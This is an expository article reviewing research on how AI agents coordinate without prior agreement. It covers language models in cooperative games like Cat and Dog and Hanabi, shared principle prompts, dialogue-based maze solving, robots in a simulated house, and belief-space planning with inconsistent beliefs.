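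Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times to see what it tends to do. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, when playing as Alice, turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. The light then carries no information, so any guess has a 50% chance of being right. This fits Grok's results when paired with itself, where it scored −0.75 on average and guessed wrong in 53% of games. Gemini 3 Pro always used the same code, so it did well when paired with itself. Only two of the smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played as strangers should. They removed the barrier as Alice and stopped as Bob if they saw only the light.

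Hayler and colleagues found the models strongly averse to the deduction of 5. That aversion can't fully explain the failures, because the safe move in Tiny Hanabi Fixed has no deduction and guarantees 8, yet GPT-5.2 failed more often there than in Cat and Dog.

The code agents' programs failed in a similar way. Each of five models wrote six programs for Cat and Dog, which earned these averages:

| Model | A program with itself | Two programs from this model | With other models' programs |
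|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| **Average** | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The third column comes from only three pairs per model, so its exact values mean little. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro would easily pass a test that paired only their own programs, and then lose points when paired with other models' programs. On average, programs from different models earned less than Alice could get by stopping immediately. The usual test, which pairs different seeds of one program, was adequate for other-play in Yokai, but the equivalent test for language models, which pairs programs from the same model, can miss the problem entirely.

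Results from the full game of Hanabi are milder. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models and found that mixed teams reliably scored between what the weaker and stronger models each scored when playing with copies of themselves. The best models averaged about 15 points out of 25. One reason may be that a Hanabi team can earn points without a shared code, as off-belief learning showed. The scoring also hides some failures, because Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing all their lives. In Hayler and colleagues' version, which has three colours, three ranks and a single life, a team that loses that life scores 0. Mixed pairs in that version scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 that high-entropy training reaches.

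### When the partner is a copy

A model that always chooses the same code could safely use the light with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling each model that its partner was an identical instance. GPT-5.2 then removed the barrier in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. The change would have made sense if the model had a fixed code, but it turned the light on for both cats and dogs.

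The two small models that had played well also got worse. When they saw a dog, they removed the barrier only about half the time, down from more than 95%. In Bob's role, they guessed more often instead of stopping. The models acted as if they shared a code with their copies, but most did not.

What models are told about their partner also matters in games where players' interests conflict. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a game about contributing to a common pot. They told the models either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing themselves, which significantly changed how much the models cooperated.

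### Newer models and more reasoning

Greater general ability doesn't reliably help in Cat and Dog. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with roughly a trillion parameters, played worse than Qwen3-14B. The table shows how often three newer models removed the barrier as Alice when they had a small, medium or large budget for reasoning:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
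| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a lot and Grok 4.5 somewhat. GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than the older GPT-5.2 at every setting. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 with little reasoning to 0.86 with a lot. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, small models were more likely to imagine a shared convention and assume that their partner would follow it. They report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 are too uncertain to show a trend. But the two small models that had played best did much worse with no reasoning at all.

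In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different kind of task. They gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, where the goal is to choose the same answer as a stranger. The models often matched or beat people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer could depend on culture. More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote a long justification and then picked the first answer on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the list.

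### How words settle ties and create them

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, each player holds card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees the choice and responds. Choosing B guarantees 8 with a sensible partner. The first player can also use A and C to signal the card, which earns 10 if both players match letters to cards in the same way. The payoffs don't favor either matching, so a method that ignores names takes the safe 8. But code agents mostly matched A with card 1 and C with card 2, because the letters and numbers are then in the same order. This let them break the tie in the same way without prior agreement, and programs from different models averaged 9.53.

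The original Tiny Hanabi has a single best code, which is C for card 1 and A for card 2. GPT-5.2 worked this out from the payoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 chose A for card 1 and B for card 2, which earns only 9 even with a partner that uses the same code. Programs from different models averaged 6.48, although having only one best code should make this game easier for strangers.

Hayler and colleagues built another game in which the two kinds of clue point to different levers. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another has a big red arrow pointing to it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, and the other models switched between the two. The agents could coordinate using either clue if they all used the same one.

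Agents that match signals to levers by order may still use different orders. In the ten-round game with levers, Alice can show a square or a circle to indicate the blue or the red lever. Grok 4.1 Fast used the order in the prompt, which listed the square first, so the square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the signals alphabetically, so the circle meant blue. If these two models played together, they would misread every signal and lose 100 points over the game. DeepSeek V3.2 used a third convention, in which Alice reveals the first lever and then uses the square for "same as last time".

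Cobben and colleagues measured how much models rely on the order of a list. They used 180 scenarios in which two copies of a model had to choose the same one of two options. When the payoffs were stated, the copies succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Shuffling the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

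The meaning of words can also help. In the game Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate a card in their partner's hand. Text agents scored about as well as people, mostly by showing a card that was the same as the target or similar to it. Code agents did poorly because they sorted the hands and matched cards by position. Text agents occasionally did this too. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its own 1C because it wanted its partner, Grok 4.1 Fast, to pick 1C. Grok had a 1C, but it noted that Claude's 1C came second in Claude's sorted hand and picked the second card in its own, 2A.

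### Cat before dog, Hund before Katze

Translating a game can change the alphabetical order of its words. Suppose both agents in Cat and Dog follow the rule "light on means the animal that comes first in the alphabet". In English that is the cat, but in German it is the dog, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Two agents with the text in the same language earn 10 every time. If one has the English text and the other has the German text, they lose 10 every time, although they follow the same rule and have the same payoffs.

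If r is the chance that the partner's text is in the same language as the agent's, the rule earns 20r − 10, the same formula as before. It beats removing the barrier only if more than three partners in four share the agent's language. Even in English, many code agents put "on" before "off", so the light meant cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so darkness meant cat. A strict alphabetical sort also puts "off" first.

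Hayler and colleagues translated the whole description of Cat and Dog into German, because two agents might visit the same website in different languages. They also tried an English version in which the light was red or blue instead of on or off. With the coloured lights, the GPT models removed the barrier more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also stopped the game more often when playing Alice, especially in German. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and GPT-5 mini played badly in every version.

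These tests compare how one model behaves with different texts. Hayler and colleagues report no game in which one agent had the English description and its partner the German one, so the loss in such pairs is only a prediction. The pairing would resemble the label-free coordination game, except that the designers in that game know that the names they use may differ. A language model with an English prompt has no indication that its partner's prompt is in German unless someone provides that information.

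The language of the prompt also affects how models play when their interests conflict. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compared several older models, including GPT-4o, under identical rules and payoffs. The models most often refused to cooperate at all when prompted in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, and the languages ranked in much the same order for every model.

### A shared text of principles

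As a counterpart to the agreed learning rule, Hayler and colleagues propose a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text of general principles that every developer adds to the prompt. Their handwritten version rules out any policy that relies on arbitrary conventions and includes two questions for finding them: whether a different, equivalent signalling code could replace the current one, and whether players in the same position could swap roles. This puts the idea behind other-play into everyday language, but the model has to spot the symmetries itself.

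It worked almost perfectly in Cat and Dog. In a later test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, all 16 combinations of Alice and Bob earned exactly 5 in every game with the text, compared with an average of about 3.3 without it. Worked examples of good coordination in three other games raised the average without the text to about 4.3, but with five games per combination, the gain could be due to chance.

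The next table shows how the handwritten text affected text agents in the seven games with high failure rates. Each model again played with a copy of itself.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, failures | Grok 4.1 Fast, average score | GPT-5.2, failures | GPT-5.2, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | −0.75 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Ad-hoc conventions | 4% → 0% | 95.80 → 50.00 | 16% → 0% | 82.71 → 50.00 |
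| Ad-hoc conventions, permuted | 8% → 4% | 82.01 → 49.64 | 14% → 2% | 76.95 → 49.91 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 7.38 → 8.22 | 10% → 18% | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% → 3% | 7.80 → 7.78 | 20% → 13% | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.69 → −15.86 | 10% → 10% | −13.00 → −13.72 |
| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 22% → 16% | 0.78 → 0.84 |

Failures became rarer in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Among those games, the average score also rose in three for Grok 4.1 Fast and in two for GPT-5.2.

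Code agents benefited less from the text. In Cat and Dog, the average score between programs from different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, and in the game with the red arrow, the agents began to consistently choose the lever worth 1.01. Elsewhere, the text made little difference or hurt performance. Code agents changed their programs in response to it, but the programs rarely handled unusual situations. The text also did not raise text agents' scores in the small version of Hanabi.

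### The cost of caution

Most of the lost points come from the two ten-round games. Agents with the shared text reveal the right lever in nearly every round, which safely earns about 50 points, but a working code could earn close to 100. Their failure results also look slightly better than they should, because constant revealing earns 50 points and Hayler and colleagues count only totals of 49.5 or less as failures.

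This much caution is unnecessary. For the version with unknown buttons, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a program in which Alice signals from the start, while Bob stops in the first round and scores 0.5. Bob then learns which lever was right, works out what the signal meant, and guesses correctly in the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. Bob doesn't have to know Alice's code in advance, as long as she sticks to it, but he has to know when the learning phase ends. Grok 4.1 Fast's plan for the same game spent two rounds on a fixed sequence of buttons, and the two programs are incompatible.

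In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the text discouraged the alphabetical code that had worked so well for code agents. The average score between different models dropped from 9.53 to 7.10, less than the 8 that the safe move guarantees. In Brittle Bridge, Grok 4.1 Fast's failures doubled because each agent waited for the other to go first. Its average score still improved, since a long wait loses far fewer points than the 1,000 lost in a collapse. Hayler and colleagues consider too much caution better than too little for the same reason. That depends on the stakes. In the ten-round games, Grok 4.1 Fast gave up almost half its points to avoid failures in 4% of episodes.

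They also used a program to search for a better list of principles. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the list, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. A language model acting as critic then revised each program to comply with the principles. A new list first had to beat the one it came from in a quick test on one game. The search then kept it only if no other list did at least as well in both games and better in one. The winning list is about a third as long as the handwritten one. It favours actions that make sense under several of the partner's plausible readings over actions that depend on one particular unstated reading.

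Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this version than with the handwritten one when it played as a text agent, although the search had used only code agents. Programs from different models also worked together somewhat better, but pairs of programs from the same model did not improve on average across the models.

Aharon and colleagues got good results with nearly the opposite advice. They asked models to choose the answer most culturally relevant to humans, and mixed groups of models then matched or beat people on both sets of questions. That advice suits questions where one answer stands out to people. Neither code stands out in Cat and Dog, but a model told to look for the obvious one would probably still decide that one was obvious, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each did.

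Both remedies assume that the agents receive the same advice. In Cat and Dog, if only Alice has the advice, she could still secure the payoff of 5, because any sensible Bob names the animal he sees. If only Bob has it, he can limit the loss by stopping for 0.5. Developers might also agree on the principles but word them differently. That could matter because *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that a model can strongly favor a suggested choice under one wording and almost never pick it after a trivial rephrasing.

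## Agents with different maps that are allowed to talk

The language models in Cat and Dog could communicate only through their moves. The game would have been trivial if Alice had been able to type "it's a cat". In zero-shot coordination, designers may not settle conventions before their agents meet, but the agents may send messages during an episode, since a message in a Dec-POMDP is just an action that the partner observes. A message in arbitrary symbols would mean no more to a stranger than Alice's light. Language models have an advantage because they already share an enormous set of conventions in the human languages they learned from much the same text.

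Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) explain in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* that, in theory, two agents with a perfect channel could share everything they observe, which would bring their problem close to the much easier one of a single planner who sees it all. This assumes that they agree about everything else. Experiments on talking agents have kept to that assumption, so the agents know the same task and differ only in what they have seen of it. This difference is milder than the one in the noisy lever games, because an agent can see which part of its map is missing but cannot tell which of its payoffs are wrong.

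### Half a maze each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had pairs of language models steer a shared marker through a maze. The maze is a 6 by 6 grid in which about 30% of the cells are walls, and the route takes 7 to 9 steps on average. Each model gets a text map with question marks over roughly half the cells, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The models take turns writing messages, up to 50 in total. They move the marker one step at a time, and only when both agree.

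The models have never trained together and may come from different developers. They know that they are talking to another agent and that both maps show the same maze. They are given a phrase for announcing that they have reached the goal, but nobody tells them how to describe cells or moves, or that the two maps together show the whole maze. A follow-up, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), tells the agents in the prompt that together they have enough information to solve the maze and don't need to explore.

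Because the models can write whatever they like, another model, GPT-4.1, reads each conversation and extracts the moves they agreed on. A program then tries many possible coordinate systems and keeps the most favourable reading. The score is

(a − b)/a,

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance still left from the last valid position. A pair that reaches the goal scores 1, and a pair that gets nowhere scores 0.

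Davidson and colleagues first tested 32 models alone. With the full map, about half of them scored close to 1. Next, each model got both half-maps at once, which gave it the same scattered information as the joint game but without a partner. This significantly lowered the scores of about a third of the models. Nearly all the models did reliably worse when playing with a copy of themselves than alone. GPT-4.1 mini, which can solve such mazes by itself, scored 0.39 with a copy and reached the goal in 1% of games. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tended to have the largest drops in score.

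GPT-5 was the main exception. Two copies scored 0.99, and the few recorded failures came from the program that interpreted the moves. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may well be smaller in current ones.

### A wall at (1, 2)

One conversation between two copies of Grok 3 shows how a pair can agree and still be wrong. The first copy wrote each cell's row before its column and reported a clear path at (1, 2). The second wrote the column first, so it also used (1, 2) to report a wall in row 2, column 1. The first copy took this as a correction, gave up a path that was open on its own map, and agreed to move down instead, into the wall. The walled cell was hidden on the first copy's map, but it had wrongly listed the cell as clear.

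The two players had compared coordinates for the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), but these are the same whether the row or the column comes first. Swapping rows and columns leaves the 6 diagonal cells in place and misplaces the other 30. This is the problem of shared labels again, here between two instances of the same model.

Stronger models guarded against it. When o3 opened a game, it stated which corner it counted from and that it gave the row before the column, wrote out its whole map, and asked about specific hidden cells. GPT-4.1 mini described only the cells next to the start.

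To test whether such groundwork matters, Davidson and colleagues had language models annotate 50 conversations for each of 53 pairings. Each agent could earn one point for confirming the start and goal, one for sharing its map and one for trying to merge the maps. Merging early added up to two points per conversation, and they divided the total by 8 to get a score between 0 and 1. This score had a correlation of 0.69 with the pairings' average results. Planning more than three moves ahead was also associated with better results, but only when the agents had laid some groundwork. The evidence is observational. Better models probably lay more groundwork and also find better routes, although the analysis controlled for rough levels of model strength.

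### Mixed pairs and the first message

The order of speaking made a large difference when the two models were not the same:

| Model A | Model B | A with a copy | B with a copy | Mixed, A opens | Mixed, B opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Grok 3 mini | GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Grok 3 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
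| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Most mixed pairs here score between what the two models score with their own copies. In contrast, self-play agents that score perfectly with their own partners can do very badly when they swap partners. When the players can talk, being the same model evidently gives them little advantage over being different models. The last row, where both models are weak, is a small exception. Claude Sonnet 4 appears to do better with others than with itself, but its copies sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program could not follow.

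Oddly, a strong partner does not make up for a weak one, even though it can veto any bad move. This seems to be partly because the strong partner imitates the weak one. When GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vague proposal to move right, o3 adopted the same step-by-step style and no longer laid out its map. Grok 3 mini did better. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread an open cell on its own map as a wall. Grok 3 mini pointed out that the map Gemini had sent earlier showed a path there, and Gemini corrected itself.

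Davidson and colleagues let o3 write the opening message, then replaced it with a weaker model for the rest of the game. This substantially raised the scores of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only its own half of the maze when it wrote the message, so it could not have given away the route. Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weak models helped less the longer they had been talking.

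A good opening message serves the same purpose as a prior convention, but agents can send it after they meet. This works only if at least one agent knows what might be ambiguous and its partner adopts the proposal. If two strong agents each opened with a different coordinate system, they would still have to settle on one.

Software work shows a similar drop. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two coding agents separate features to add to the same program and let them message each other. Their success rate was on average at least 30% lower than that of one agent adding both features. Human pairs solved 9 in 10 tasks under conditions where the agents solved 3 in 10, so dividing the work was not itself the obstacle. Some agents sent vague or inaccurate messages. Others communicated well but then broke their commitments, which no coordinate system would prevent.

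### Two robots in a house

A house is too large to describe in one message, as agents can do with a maze. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür placed a four-legged robot and a humanoid in a simulated home, with the same language model planning for each. Both receive the same instruction, such as putting an apple on the counter and a book on the shelf, but only the humanoid can clean, fill or switch on objects. They start in different rooms, and each builds a private world graph as it explores, which is a tree of rooms, furniture and objects. Their motor skills always work and they share the same rules, so at the start their knowledge differs only in what they have seen.

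The agents write in ordinary language, with a label such as "plan" or "status" in front of each message. In one version, sending a message uses up a turn in which the agent could have acted. In another, messages are free and travel along with actions. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged talking. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results were:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Conflicting actions | Dialogue turns per episode |
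|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Messages cost a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages cost a turn, talking encouraged | 47.1% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Free messages | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free messages, talking encouraged | 39.2% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Two agents conflict here when, planning at the same step, they choose the same action on the same target. Across three models, costed messages cut conflicts by 41 to 93 percentage points, but task success also fell, by 37 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 18 for Sonnet and 5 for Mistral Large. These models are old, and the sample is modest. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report 80 episodes, but all five success rates in the table correspond to whole numbers out of 51, not 80.

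The silent agents duplicated each other's work almost constantly and still finished most tasks. If two robots look for the same apple, one of them wastes its time, but the apple gets found, and the limit of 10,000 simulator steps left time for such waste. A false report does more harm because it can make both agents stop looking. In one episode, the agents' messages led them to believe wrongly that they had finished, and they scored zero. Talking could also help. In another episode, the task was to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. The silent pair completed a third of the task, and the talking pair completed all of it.

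### Measuring whether the agents' pictures converge

To find out whether dialogue brought the agents' pictures of the house together, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür kept two sets for each agent. V contains everything it has seen. B contains V plus everything its partner has mentioned to it. The overlap of two sets is the number of items they have in common divided by the number of items in either. Observation convergence is the overlap of the two V sets, and belief convergence is the overlap of the two B sets. The difference,

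alignment gap = belief convergence − observation convergence,

is the part that talk contributes.

Suppose each agent has seen six objects, four of which both have seen. Their observation convergence is 4/8, or 0.50. If the robot tells the humanoid about one of the two objects that only the robot has seen, belief convergence rises to 5/8 and the gap is about +0.13. If it mentions an object that neither has seen, belief convergence drops to 4/9 and the gap is about −0.06.

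With costed messages, Sonnet's gap was −0.15 at the end of the episode. About two thirds of the objects in its messages were ones neither agent had seen, either invented or merely expected. Only 59 of 511 mentions were of objects that the sender had seen and the partner had not. Without the unseen objects, the gap would have been +0.19. With free messages, the agents mostly repeated their status, and the gap remained slightly negative.

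Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that the problem is the content of the messages, and the free-message condition supports this because success did not recover when talking no longer used up turns. But their measure has weaknesses. An unseen object enters only the listener's set, even if the speaker also believes it exists, so two agents that share a false belief count as having drifted apart. The sets also record which objects exist but not where they are, so two agents could have identical sets while one thinks the apple is in the kitchen and the other thinks it is in the bedroom.

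Even the corrected figure is less encouraging than it looks. Observation convergence was 0.92 for silent agents, which reached it by both walking through the whole house, and 0.67 for agents with costed messages. Adding 0.19 brings the talking agents to 0.86, which is still below the silent pair.

### Checking the partner's choice without asking

In both experiments, the agents decide what is worth mentioning, whereas robots with explicit probability models can calculate it. Kundu, Rafaeli Shimron and colleagues (2024), in *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*, use the fact that two robots can make the same choice without having the same beliefs. Each robot works out the best joint action, meaning one action for each robot, from three viewpoints: its own readings, every set of readings its partner might have, and every set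 its partner might think this robot has. If the same joint action is best in every case, the robot acts without communicating. Otherwise the robots share readings and repeat the check.

Three viewpoints are enough, rather than an endless sequence of "I know that you know", because the last two depend only on the history and models that both robots share. Both robots therefore calculate the same answer.

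Agents can agree on a choice and still choose badly. Suppose two robots have to inspect one of two cells together, Right or Down, and want to pick the one they are less sure about. Before any sensor readings, the chance of a fire is 50% in Right and 20% in Down. Each robot has one private reading of Right from a sensor that is correct 75% of the time.

| Readings of Right | Chance of fire in Right | Better cell to inspect |
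|---|---|---|
| One reading, "empty" | 25% | Right |
| One reading, "fire" | 75% | Right |
| Two readings, both "empty" | 10% | Down |
| Two readings, one of each | 50% | Right |
| Two readings, both "fire" | 90% | Down |

A robot with one reading prefers Right, whatever that reading is. Under the method of Kundu and colleagues, both robots go Right without communicating. But if both have read "empty", their combined data favour Down.

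Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, have each robot aim for the choice that the pooled data would support. Let h be what the robot knows and d a possible set of readings that its partner has not shared. The robot first calculates, for each joint action a,

P(a is best) = the total probability, given h, of every d for which a is best given h and d together.

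A robot that has read "empty" assigns a probability of 0.25 · 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.75, or 62.5%, to its partner having read the same, so Down is the better cell with that probability. The designer sets a tolerance ε, and the robot picks the most likely joint action if its probability exceeds 1 − ε. The robot therefore picks Down if ε = 0.4 but communicates if ε = 0.3.

The second calculation is about the partner:

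P(partner picks a) = the total probability, given h, of every d with which the partner would pick a.

For this, the robot runs the partner's first calculation once for each d. A partner that read "empty" gets 62.5% for Down by the same arithmetic. A partner that read "fire" thinks there is a 62.5% chance that the other robot read "fire" too, which also makes Down the better cell. The partner picks Down in both cases, so the robot can be certain they will agree but only 62.5% sure that the choice is right.

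The robots may gain from sharing data even after settling on an action. Each estimates the difference between the result it expects with the pooled data and the result it expects with only its own data. If the difference exceeds a second threshold, δ, they communicate.

### What the guarantee covers

If both probabilities are 1, the robots are certain to choose the same joint action, and given all their data it is the best among fixed sequences of actions, which do not adapt to what the robots see along the way. In less certain cases, Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman multiply the two probabilities to get the chance that both hold. That is correct in the example, where one of them is 1, but in general they are not independent because both depend on the same unknown readings. If each is 80%, the product is 64%, but the true chance could be anything from 60% to 80%.

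They tested the method on simulated fire detection, with two robots and four rounds of planning on a 4 by 4 grid. The return measures how much uncertainty about the fires remains, and values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Inconsistent choices | Communication | Return on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share everything | 0% | 100% | −7.44 |
| Never share | 50% | 0% | −7.57 |
| Earlier method, relaxed | 25% | 12.5% | −7.55 |
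| New method, δ = 0.1 | 25% | 12.5% | −7.45 |
| New method, δ = 0.05 | 25% | 62.5% | −7.42 |

The new method achieves nearly the same returns as full sharing with an eighth of the communication. But the returns have margins of error of about 0.4, several times the differences between methods. The robots also made inconsistent choices a quarter of the time, because ε was 0.8, which lets a robot act on a choice with an estimated chance of only a little more than 20% of being best. Computation grows quickly with the number of unshared readings, and both methods handle only two robots.

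Both robots know the initial probabilities, the reward, the transition model and both observation models from the start. They use the same selection rule and thresholds, and Kundu and colleagues add a common rule for breaking ties. In the fire tests, the robots also know each other's positions and actions. This setup includes the full standard assumption of a commonly known environment, plus an agreed planning method, and only the readings are private.

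The fire example shows what happens without it. Suppose the second robot's designer entered a sensor accuracy of 60% instead of 75%. That robot calculates a 31% chance of fire in Right even after two "empty" readings, so it prefers Right whatever the readings are. It goes Right, certain that its partner will too. The first robot goes Down, equally certain that its partner will do the same. Neither robot's check finds any risk of disagreement. Sharing the readings would not help, because even if both robots knew that both readings were "empty", the first would still prefer Down and the second Right.

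### Lost messages and misread ones

In all of these set-ups except the coding tasks, messages reach the partner intact by design. In the electronic mail game, messages can get lost and no number of confirmations produces common knowledge, although agents with a shared reward can often do without it. If a message between the robots that check each other's choices got lost, the sender would add its reading to the common history and the partner would not. The two would then start every later check with different ideas of what they both know. A confirmation would catch most such cases, but it can get lost too.

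Confirming a move does little to catch a misreading. The two copies of Grok 3 confirmed their move to each other and were both still wrong, because each interpreted the other's reply in its own coordinates. They needed a statement that would be true in one coordinate system and false in the other, such as "the top right corner is (1, 6)". Giving the position and coordinates of any one cell that isn't on the diagonal is enough to tell the two systems apart, but an agent will do this only if it suspects that there might be two systems.

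Differences in the agents' models of the task are even harder to resolve, because designers rarely think to mention what they take for granted. The second fire robot could reveal its mistake by reporting that it treats the sensor as 60% accurate. But the robots in the methods of Kundu and colleagues and of Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman send each other only their observations and actions.
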